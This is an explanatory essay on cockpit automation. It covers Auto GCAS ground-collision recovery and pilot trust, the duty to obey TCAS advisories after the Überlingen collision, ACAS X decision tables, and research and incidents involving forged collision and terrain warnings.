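In May 2016 a student pilot from an allied country was training in Arizona when he pulled more than 8 g in a turn and lost consciousness. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over 3 miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, could only shout "Two recover" over the radio. By Shapiro's account, the student was less than four seconds from death when the jet rolled upright and began to climb. He regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled harder himself, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. O'Sullivan could not tell whether the student or the computer had saved the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording.

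The student later met the testers at Edwards, in an auditorium named after Major Aaron George, a test pilot from their squadron. George and a photographer died in 2001 when their F-16, which lacked the system, flew into the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the squadron's commander said an automatic recovery could have saved them.

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, by the latest count. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, gave these figures at a conference in December 2026 while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force once expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining years of service, so it has already saved more lives than expected.

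Counting saves means judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, and experts sometimes disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in F-22 fighters. In 2020 a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled past the vertical and was diving at about 600 miles per hour when the system recovered the jet. In 2021 the system pulled another F-22 out of a steep dive towards the Pacific while its pilot was searching for an opponent in a practice dogfight. In 2016 it only sounded an alert over the Gulf of Mexico, and the pilot recovered by hand. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, whereas Lockheed Martin, following a separate Defense Department analysis, counts only the Alaska incident.

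The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 ground collisions. If so, and if such collisions cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, Auto GCAS could prevent nearly three-quarters of those deaths. However, the 98 per cent is the share of past accidents that the design should have prevented. The count of saves cannot confirm that figure, because the count omits any crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even if there were no such crashes, 12 successes out of 12 would show only that the true rate is probably above 78 per cent.

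The flight tests are stronger evidence that the recovery itself works. By 2010 the system had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, which puts the failure rate under test conditions below about 0.2 per cent. A jet could still crash if the pilot had switched the system off, the map or position was wrong, or the jet did not have the system. In about 2022, the Safety Center said that roughly two-thirds of Air Force F-16s had it.

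The F-22 has a cruder version that uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain. This works well over the sea, but a minimum high enough to clear the tallest mountain in an area also keeps the pilot out of every valley there.

### What pilots trusted, and what worried them

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards. The pilots cared most that the system did not intervene when they did not need it. They also trusted it because they had repeatedly watched it work, and because it recovers the way they were trained to, by rolling to wings level and then pulling 5 g.

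The fourth reason was a pair of chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move towards each other as a recovery approaches and meet when it is due. The pilots said this helped them anticipate the system. A busy pilot can ignore such a cue, so it avoids much of the nuisance of a warning.

The engineers largely agreed with the pilots. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers to choose from a ten-level scale of automation, which ran from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell the human. Eighty per cent chose level 7, as did 65 per cent of the test pilots. At that level, the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. On average, the engineers trusted the system slightly less than they thought its abilities deserved. They called this "healthy skepticism" and thought it appropriate for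 people responsible for someone else's life.

Test pilots and engineers had seen far more of the system than an ordinary squadron pilot would. An online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots found that trust depended on the pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. Only 17 of them, about 12 per cent, had experienced an activation, so stories about saves and nuisance activations probably had a large influence on the others' trust.

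Interviews from the first year of a field study with F-16 pilots gave similar results. The pilots generally trusted Auto GCAS, and reports of lives saved increased their trust. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware rather than the idea behind the system. They did not think an activation harmed a pilot's reputation, which matters because a pilot who feared ridicule might switch the system off.

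Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that someone who believes the system will always save them may fly more brazenly and use it "as a combat tool", and that the chevrons could help by showing exactly how much room is left. AFRL reports that an F-35 test director told pilots not to treat it as "a crutch". If the system prevents 98 per cent of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many near-crashes for as many to die as without it, which seems very unlikely. But the 98 per cent figure depends on pilots flying as they did before, and a pilot who dives lower to use up the margin may create situations in which the system performs worse.

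Pilots who accepted Auto GCAS did not necessarily accept automatic avoidance of other aircraft. When researchers interviewed more than 160 fighter pilots about this technology and about uncrewed wingmen, the pilots worried about interference at critical moments, hacking, extra workload and the loss of human judgement. They also wanted to know what the machine was going to do. It is reasonable for pilots to treat avoiding aircraft differently from avoiding the ground, since fighters have to fly much closer to each other than to terrain. The Air Force flight-tested a system for avoiding other aircraft in 2017, but it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft when AFRL described it a few years later.

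### From full override to partial control

Pilots at first insisted on having the final say. The early test team agreed, and let the pilot override the automatic recovery at any time by moving the stick. Mark Skoog of NASA, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, says they changed their minds because, in tests over all kinds of terrain, even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height. In hard pull-ups, an override lasting 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet.

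The jet in the example dive falls 53 metres (about 170 feet) in 0.3 seconds anyway. The override makes it lose more height than that because it also leaves the aircraft pointing further down, or banked so that its lift no longer acts upwards, and the recovery has to correct this before the aircraft can gain height. A disoriented pilot is quite likely to move the stick the wrong way, like the airline pilots who felt a bank opposite to the one their instruments showed.

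Skoog's team came to accept that giving pilots total override authority meant less protection. Auto GCAS therefore ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery but lets the pilot pull harder, up to the limits of the wing, as the student in Arizona did. The pilot can stop the recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

This arrangement is more useful than the usual options of full override or none. The pilot can easily add to the recovery, has to make a deliberate effort to cancel it, and cannot spoil it with a small mistake. The arrangement depends on knowing in advance which inputs help, and near the ground, pulling up nearly always does.

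### With a missile behind the aircraft

Auto GCAS and a missile-evasion agent both take over a fighter for a few seconds to save it. But much of Auto GCAS's success comes from having to avoid only the ground, which is mapped and does not move. A missile-evasion agent faces a moving threat that must first be identified as hostile, and attackers can adapt their tactics after earlier encounters.

Waiting is also riskier against a missile. When the threat is the ground, delaying the recovery adds no danger until the last safe moment, which depends on the aircraft's own performance and the map. Against the simple missile described earlier, a 7 g turn begun half a second before impact gives a miss of only about 5 metres, compared with about 19 for the best-timed turn. The best moment to turn depends on the missile's lag, which the defending aircraft doesn't know, so a system that waited for certainty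 to spare the pilot a nuisance could turn too late.

Predictability is another advantage of Auto GCAS that would become a weakness against an enemy. Pilots trust the system partly because it always levels the wings and pulls up. If a jet always dodged missiles in the same way, an enemy could use that pattern to design missiles that were harder to evade.

The two aims can conflict. Pilots may dive lower than Auto GCAS allows to hide behind a hill or make the aircraft harder for a missile to hit. In the example dive, a 5 g pull loses 450 metres, but an F-16 can pull 9 g, which loses only about 230. A conscious pilot prepared to pull that hard could therefore begin the pull-up about 220 metres lower than the system would. If the pilot deliberately waited that long, Auto GCAS would take control first and lift the aircraft back towards the threat.

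Auto GCAS is meant not to interfere with pilots even when they fly low deliberately, but LeClair and colleagues, some of whom helped test it on fighters, say that combat missions make some interference unavoidable. A pilot could switch it off before entering defended airspace, but that is worthwhile only if flying lower reduces the risk from missiles by more than it raises the risk of hitting the ground. If flying lower cuts the chance of a missile hit from 20 to 15 per cent, for example, it must raise the chance of hitting the ground by less than 5 percentage points. Frightened pilots pulling high g near the ground are the people Auto GCAS exists to protect, so switching it off may often be the wrong choice. Some might even do better to leave it on and dive harder, trusting it to pull them out. Lyons and colleagues warn against this misuse, and nobody should recommend it without tests, but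 it may be a reasonable gamble under fire.

An enemy can also attack the data Auto GCAS depends on, which come from GPS and a stored map. If the jet's position is corrupted, the system compares its flight path with the wrong terrain.

The way Auto GCAS supervises whoever is flying is the part most likely to carry over to missile evasion. In Hook and colleagues' design, a simple monitor checks a more complicated controller, which may be a human or an autopilot, and takes over only when a crash is imminent. That controller could also be a missile-evasion agent. Niu and colleagues' agent had no information about its own height, and a ground monitor would catch some of such an agent's unsafe dives. Engineers would need to test the two together, because an agent trained without the monitor would have no experience of a sudden 5 g pull in the middle of an escape, and would still have to evade the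 missile when it regained control.

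## Collision avoidance between aircraft: when the crew must obey the machine

Unlike Auto GCAS, which takes the controls from the pilot, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners chooses the manoeuvre but usually leaves the pilot to fly it. The crew must follow its instruction even if an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite. Regulators made that duty explicit after a 2002 collision in which one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. TCAS deals with accidents, not attacks, but it is a rare case of people having a legal duty to carry out a computer's emergency decision.

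### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries from ground radar with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS sends its own queries to nearby transponders and uses the replies to track each aircraft. It then divides the distance by the closing speed, as in the missile example, to estimate the time until the closest approach. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the American scientist John Morrel. Setting the alarm by time gives the same warning of a fast jet as of a slow light aircraft, whereas setting it by distance would give less warning of the jet.

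TCAS normally alerts the crew in two stages. A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") tells them to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that they do not direct both crews to climb or both to descend. TCAS can also help a crew avoid an aircraft that lacks the system, as long as that aircraft's transponder reports its altitude, but it cannot detect one whose transponder is off. In 2006 a business jet's transponder stopped working over Brazil without its crew realising, and the jet hit a Boeing 737, killing all 154 people aboard the airliner.

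The design assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds and changes the load on the aircraft by 0.25 g, until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 metres per second). If TCAS then calls for 2,500 feet per minute, it allows 2.5 seconds and up to 0.35 g. These are gentle movements compared with the 5 g pull of Auto GCAS. The height gained or lost is:

height change = vertical speed × (time available − delay − half the time spent accelerating)

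With 36 seconds available, an aircraft that responds correctly climbs or descends 7.6 × (36 − 5 − 1.6), or about 220 metres. If two aircraft start at the same altitude and both respond correctly, they pass about 450 metres apart. If only one responds and the other flies level, they pass about 220 metres apart.

TCAS can rely on a pilot who reacts fairly slowly, because the computer detects and recognises the threat and chooses the manoeuvre, leaving the pilot only to carry it out. The computer's steps take up most of the time in the FAA's chart.

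### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Shortly after 11:30 p.m. local time, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and was also dealing with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and, without his knowledge, his visual conflict alert. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but could not get through.

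BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154M |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend 1,000 feet quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend". The captain soon begins to descend | TCAS: "climb, climb". The pilot is already pushing the nose down |
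| 33 | | The copilot points out the climb instruction. The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent". The captain complies | |
| 13 | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice the message | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot objects again, but the descent continues |
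| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Each aircraft had descended about 340 metres before they collided, so if either had stayed level, the other would have passed well beneath it. The controller's order came too late to preserve the required separation, but it would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not also been descending. Both aircraft could have been saved if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed the collision-avoidance system.

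The Tupolev's crew had reasons to obey the controller, who had told them twice to descend and said the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, which would put it above them as they descended. But the Boeing had already left that height, so the crew, like the Gettysburg's, were reasoning from false information. The controller also told them it was on their right when it was on their left. They had seen its lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height in the dark. The copilot, who had no official role on the flight, was right both times he spoke, but nobody supported him.

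TCAS can reverse its advisories if one crew goes the wrong way, but it did not here. A reversal required, among other conditions, that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending almost side by side with less than 100 feet between them. The designers set these conditions because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust the system. They later improved the reversal logic in version 7.1, which Europe has required on larger aircraft since December 2015.

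### Why the advisory outranks the controller

BFU blamed the late order and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory, but also found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, yet described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) procedures let pilots use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised with it in a simulator.

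Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller said. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to respond immediately and follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

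Pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless doing so "would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". A stall warning takes precedence, for example, because an aircraft that loses lift cannot climb. TCAS withdraws its resolution advisory when a ground-proximity warning sounds, and it issues none below about 1,000 feet. Crews may also switch to traffic advisories alone in some situations, such as after an engine failure. A pilot who cannot comply with a resolution advisory must still never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO explained in a letter to member states that doing so may reduce the separation between the aircraft, especially when their two systems have coordinated their advisories.

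German and American guidance in 2002 let crews disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and were sure of missing it. EUROCONTROL now says pilots should not try to judge during the event whether an advisory is necessary. This strongly restricts people with thousands of hours of experience, but a crew can see only part of the encounter. Even a pilot who correctly judges that descending would be safer at that moment may not know that the other crew has just been told to descend.

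A crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation", according to a 2001 FAA circular that BFU quotes.

### How well crews comply

Pilots do not always follow collision-avoidance advisories. EUROCONTROL has ranked this failure among Europe's top five operational safety hazards, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025).

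A single compliance percentage means little unless it separates slow responses from opposite ones. EUROCONTROL assesses compliance 8 or 12 seconds after the advisory. Eight seconds is about the earliest fair moment, since the standard response takes 5 seconds to begin and about 3 more to reach 1,500 feet per minute. But the Boeing's captain at Überlingen took about 12 seconds to reach that rate, and BFU judged that he had responded correctly. At 8 seconds, the TCAS data, which lag slightly behind the aircraft, showed a descent of less than 400 feet per minute. A strict test at 8 seconds could have counted him as non-compliant along with the Tupolev's crew, who did the opposite of what their advisory instructed.

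Crews sometimes respond wrongly because the instruction is unclear. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 crew who were climbing when TCAS told them to "adjust vertical speed". They climbed much faster, which nearly caused a collision. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced that phrase with "level off", which tells the pilot what to do.

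NASA has measured deliberate disobedience in tests of ACAS Xr, a new collision-avoidance system for helicopters and similar aircraft. It can command turns as well as climbs and descents. In NASA's *Hazard Perception & Avoidance (HPA) Assured Vehicle Automation 1 Sim* (2023), six pilots flew a simulated electric aircraft that could take off vertically. The researchers counted an advisory as disobeyed if the pilot ignored it or manoeuvred in a different direction or dimension. They compared a mode similar to TCAS with one that also suggested manoeuvres earlier:

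| Phase of flight | Disobeyed in TCAS-like mode | Disobeyed in mode with earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 11 of 60 (18%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Hover | 8 of 60 (13%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Approach | No resolution advisories | 11 of 60 (18%) |

The pilots disobeyed about one advisory in five overall. Many thought that levelling off would not give enough separation. Others stopped a descent early because they were getting too close to the ground, which the airliner rule might well allow as an exception.

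Some of their objections were sound. During the approaches, two pilots obeyed an instruction to level off and still came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. The developers then changed the system to stop issuing that instruction near airports and to leave more room above terrain. But human judgement also failed in the approaches without resolution advisories, where two encounters were equally close after pilots had seen the other aircraft and chosen their own manoeuvres. Disobedience during tests can help engineers find bad advisories, but pilots who disobey in service can prevent a good advisory from working.

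Rorie and Smith report in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* that when NASA flew the revised system on a real helicopter in October 2023, the pilots overrode none of its 22 resolution advisories. Twenty-two advisories are too few to show that the problem had gone away, since the true override rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent. The helicopter also stayed above 1,500 feet, which removed the pilots' main reason for disobeying in the simulator. The planned paths already kept the aircraft apart, so the pilots could let a poor advisory continue without much danger.

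The pilots still objected to three. One commanded a 122-degree turn that took the helicopter in the same direction as the other aircraft. The other two changed from climb to level off and back to climb within seconds, which made the system seem unreliable. The pilots took 2 seconds to respond by hand at cruising speed but about 7 at low speed, longer than the system is designed for. At low speed they also had to accelerate, but the system gave no spoken instruction to do so.

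### ACAS X: calculating the advisories in advance

ACAS Xr belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the FAA is developing to succeed TCAS. TCAS compares each encounter with thresholds its designers wrote into the software. According to FlightGlobal, ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, instead uses a statistical model of where the other aircraft may go and treats the choice of advisory as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each action affects which situations are likely to come next.

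Designers assign a very high cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing or changing an advisory. A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the closest approach. For every combination of heights, vertical speeds and time remaining, it calculates:

cost of an action = its immediate cost + average, over possible next situations, of the lowest cost from there

The computer does this work before the aircraft flies and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, looks up a score for each action and chooses the action with the best score. Because its measurements are uncertain, it averages each action's score over the situations the aircraft might be in.

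Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an advisory a penalty of 0.01. Another aircraft is climbing from below and will probably level off before it becomes a danger. An advisory now would leave a 0.1 per cent chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 0.011. If the system waits and the other aircraft levels off, the penalty is zero. If the aircraft keeps climbing, a later advisory leaves a 3 per cent chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 0.04. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that the aircraft keeps climbing is below 0.011 ÷ 0.04, or 27.5 per cent. A system with a fixed threshold might issue the advisory anyway.

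In European simulations covering 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa cut resolution advisories from 1,624 to 638, or from one every 7,400 hours to one every 18,800. The experimental ground-avoidance system for the Cessna would have intervened about twice an hour. Avoiding terrain near a busy airport is a different task from avoiding other aircraft, but pilots will find it easier to accept a machine that interrupts them a few times in a career.

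ACAS Xa also improved safety in simulations. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) describes simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL summarises the results as a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. When pilots followed their advisories, the ratio was 4.9 per cent for TCAS and 3.7 to 4.2 per cent for ACAS Xa. When one pilot did not, ACAS Xa improved safety by about 47 per cent over TCAS. TCAS did slightly better in some encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. The European Union (2025) now accepts either system on airliners.

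Engineers can look up the action for any situation in the table, which they cannot do with Niu and colleagues' missile-evasion agent. The table's quality still depends on how designers assume other aircraft will behave and on the penalties they set for each outcome. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary advisories are worth accepting to prevent one collision. The method could also be used against a missile, but designers would have to estimate the probable movements of an opponent who was trying to make those estimates wrong.

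### Letting the autopilot obey

Better calculations matter less if pilots don't follow the result. As a rough estimate:

remaining risk = share obeyed × risk ratio + share not obeyed

If crews obey 90 per cent of advisories, TCAS leaves 14.4 per cent of the original risk. Replacing it with the best version of ACAS Xa lowers that to 13.3 per cent, while keeping TCAS and raising compliance to 95 per cent lowers it to 9.7 per cent. These figures assume that disobeying an advisory leaves the risk unchanged, so they ignore both manoeuvres opposite to the advisory and any help from the other aircraft. Even so, they are a good argument for automating the response.

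Airbus offers several types of airliner with an autopilot function that can fly resolution advisories. After a traffic advisory, the pilot announces "TCAS blue", checks that the automatic thrust is engaged and decides whether to leave the autopilot on. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot flies it while the crew watch the vertical speed, or the crew fly it by hand using guidance on the display. As of September 2021, about a third of Airbus A330s and a slightly smaller share of the A320 family operated with the function enabled. It was not yet available with ACAS Xa when EUROCONTROL published its guide.

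The autopilot begins within 3 to 5 seconds and uses 0.15 to 0.25 g, and it starts the gentlest manoeuvres soonest. EUROCONTROL says it is designed to do at least as well as manual flying. A pilot who responds in 2 seconds can start sooner than the autopilot, so the main gain is consistency. Unlike the pilots in the stall experiment, an autopilot is not affected by surprise, and it is less likely to overreact and send the aircraft towards a third aircraft.

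A second Airbus function prevents some resolution advisories. If an aircraft is climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another, TCAS may order an avoiding manoeuvre even though the autopilot is about to level off. After a traffic advisory, the Airbus function slows the climb early, which usually prevents the order.

The main objection to automatic responses is that the autopilot will follow a bad advisory as reliably as a good one. It can also make mistakes when following a good advisory. In NASA's flight tests, the software that flew the advisories once failed to stop a turn after ACAS Xr had cancelled it. The pilot noticed and reported the error, but a crew that relies on the system might be slower to notice. Pilots also lose practice at manual responses, which they still need when the autopilot is off or has failed.

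Procedures do not yet fully account for autopilots that can follow an advisory. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* tells pilots to disengage the autopilot before following an advisory, although it also tells them to adhere to company procedures, which may differ. Airlines that use the Airbus function need to train their crews explicitly to leave the autopilot on, or the conflicting instructions could make pilots hesitate when an advisory is issued.

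With the autopilot flying, the crew supervise it and may have half a minute to intervene, compared with about 1.5 seconds in an Auto GCAS recovery. In that time they can notice that the aircraft is not following the advisory and take over, but they can rarely establish that the advisory itself is wrong, because they would also need to know what the other aircraft's crew are doing. An override is therefore useful when the autopilot fails to follow the advisory, but dangerous if the pilot uses it to fly opposite to the advisory.

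### When the other aircraft does not cooperate

It is reasonable for airliner crews to obey the machine, giving up some individual judgement in return for predictable behaviour, because both crews want to miss each other and can expect the other to follow the same rule. The manoeuvre is also simple, since the crew only have to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Following an unnecessary advisory usually changes their altitude by little more than a few hundred feet.

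TCAS relies on the other aircraft's transponder, and an attacker has no reason to cooperate. Under EUROCONTROL's guidance for military interceptions, fighter pilots who approach an airliner covertly, for example because they suspect a hijacking, switch off their civil transponders well before they come within range. The airliner's crew then receive no advisory, so they do not begin an avoidance manoeuvre that the fighter pilot might mistake for a hostile act. A hostile pilot could use the same method to approach undetected, or might broadcast forged signals to provoke a manoeuvre.

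As with Auto GCAS, predictable manoeuvres would help an attacker, who could aim ahead of an aircraft known to be climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. A missile carries no transponder, so TCAS would not warn the crew of one.

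## False and forged warnings

A crew that must obey collision warnings will also obey a forged one, so anyone who can forge a warning can make the aircraft climb or descend without touching its controls, much as people can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. A forger can also set off so many false alarms that crews stop responding to real ones.

### Phantom aircraft in the laboratory

TCAS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so researchers had long suspected that someone could forge them. For years, the way TCAS measures distance protected it. It times another aircraft's reply to calculate how far away that aircraft is, so a forger who replies too slowly creates a phantom aircraft too distant to trigger an alert. In one earlier attempt, the delay put the phantom about 900 kilometres away.

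*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) describes the first forgeries that arrived fast enough. In indoor tests with certified aircraft equipment and commercially available radios, the researchers put phantom aircraft on the traffic display and triggered resolution advisories against them. They estimate that an attacker about 4 kilometres from an airliner at cruising speed would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of triggering an advisory before the airliner had covered that distance.

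That estimate comes from a test with no other radio traffic. Outdoors, an attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals among many, transmit at high power and track a fast-moving target precisely. Longo and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which attacks on ACAS X succeeded in 44 to 79 per cent of cases and moved the aircraft by an average of 590 feet (180 metres). Airliners often pass only 1,000 feet above one another, so a phantom could close more than half of that gap.

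The team also found a way to switch off resolution advisories from outside the aircraft. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, described both weaknesses in a January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. Newer equipment fixes the second weakness, but the agency knew of no fix for phantom aircraft. It considered either attack unlikely outside a laboratory and had no reports of a real one. The manufacturers that replied to the researchers saw no need to act themselves, because the flaw lies in the standard they all follow.

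### The alerts near Reagan airport

On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received instructions to descend to avoid an aircraft that none of them could see. The alerts continued on and off for three hours. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people. According to OPSGROUP's *DC False Alerts*, the crews who received the alerts followed the correct procedures and kept a safe distance from other traffic.

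In a letter, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) cited ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in the first week of March. They wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced them to a Secret Service counter-drone system, which the Secret Service had operated outside the agreed limits and without notifying the FAA. Senator Ted Cruz said the Secret Service and the Navy had gone ahead with testing despite an FAA warning (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

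*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the events from radio recordings and 110 data messages that the aircraft broadcast during their advisories. It identified eight aircraft that received resolution advisories that day. All but four of the messages gave the same altitude for the intruder, which random interference would be unlikely to produce. The intruder also appeared close to each aircraft in turn, typically about 370 metres away, so a real aircraft would have had to follow them down the approach. Visibility was good enough for pilots to have seen a real aircraft, and controllers saw nothing on radar.

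The researchers conclude that a ground transmitter faking its distance fits the data best. They place it near restricted airspace, which agrees with the FAA's account. But they note that a hostile state could have chosen such a spot to cast suspicion on the US government.

There is therefore strong evidence that these crews responded to false signals, but only weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive them. Cruz himself called the disruption inadvertent. Crews on a busy approach had to manoeuvre around an aircraft that did not exist, soon after CISA had judged this unlikely. A deliberate attacker could choose a worse moment, such as when another aircraft was just below.

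### "Pull up" at 32,000 feet

False terrain warnings are far more common than phantom aircraft. Like Auto GCAS, an airliner's ground-proximity warning system checks the aircraft's position against a map, but it only issues a "pull up" warning and the crew must fly the manoeuvre. Jamming blocks the satellite signals that supply the position, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the system may check the wrong part of the map. Armed forces jam and spoof these signals mainly to divert drones and missiles, but this also affects passing airliners.

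*GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) records 15,023 terrain warnings during cruise from January 2023 to September 2024, or 1.2 per 1,000 flights. The rate rose by 298 per cent over that period. In a separate dataset, crews reported only 0.19 terrain warnings per 1,000 flights. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different flights, but it suggests that many warnings go unreported.

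Aircraft lost GPS 57.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2025, about twice the 2021 rate, according to provisional data in the *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Aviación al Día (2026) reports that spoofing incidents had risen by 193 per cent since 2023 and jamming by 67 per cent.

In March 2024, American Airlines captain Dan Carey heard a "pull up!" warning over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, which is higher than any mountain on Earth, and knew it was false (Tong and Churchill, 2024, *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*). Other crews have obeyed false warnings and climbed steeply without coordinating with air traffic control, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) by the European regulator, EASA.

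Because terrain warnings outrank traffic alerts, a false terrain warning can send an aircraft towards other traffic and suppress the alert about that traffic. The ranking makes sense when the terrain warning is true, because the ground is certain to be there and the other aircraft may turn away.

In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that satellite receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after the aircraft left the affected area. An airliner covers about 450 kilometres in that time, so a fault that starts in a war zone can last into an approach over hills. There the warning system may call "pull up" for no reason, or fail to sound when it should.

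### Qantas Flight 72

False sensor data can cause a dangerous manoeuvre without any attacker. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of the three units supplying its flight-control computers with airspeed, altitude and other data began to send false spikes. Some of these were in the angle at which the wings met the air. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down, as they would to prevent a stall, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

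The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. In the stall experiment described earlier, surprised pilots took about four seconds to make their first significant input. The first dive command ended before most crews could have responded, so they were effectively out of the loop even though they were at the controls.

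An ATSB interim report noted that the other two units worked correctly throughout. The computers had enough information to reject the spikes, but a software flaw let a rare pattern of bad data through. Meanwhile, the crew received false stall and overspeed warnings, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*. A stall warning normally means that an aircraft is too slow and an overspeed warning that it is too fast, so the contradiction was a strong clue that the data were wrong.

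Investigators never found out what made the unit fail. Australian Aviation quotes their finding that this was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and Airbus redesigned the software afterwards. That is an excellent record against random faults, which produce the harmful pattern only by chance, but it would offer little reassurance against an attacker who knew the pattern and could feed it to the computers.

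### How many alarms are real

The more often an alarm is real, the more a violent response makes sense. The share of real alarms depends on the quality of the detector, but also on how common attacks are:

share of alarms that are real = (a × d) ÷ [a × d + (1 − a) × f]

Here, *a* is the chance of an attack on a flight, *d* is the chance that the system detects it, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a flight without an attack.

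Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone fires a missile at one passenger flight in 10 million in peaceful airspace. The aircraft's missile-warning system detects 99 per cent of missiles and raises a false alarm on one flight in 10,000. Over 10 million flights, it will raise about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones.

Now suppose that the same aircraft evacuates people from a besieged city, where someone fires at one flight in 200. With the same detector, almost every alarm is real. But war also brings flares, jamming and missiles aimed at other aircraft, which might raise the false-alarm rate to one flight in 50:

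| Hypothetical setting | Flights attacked | Flights with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful airspace | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Besieged city, same false-alarm rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 98% |
| Besieged city, more false alarms | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 20% |

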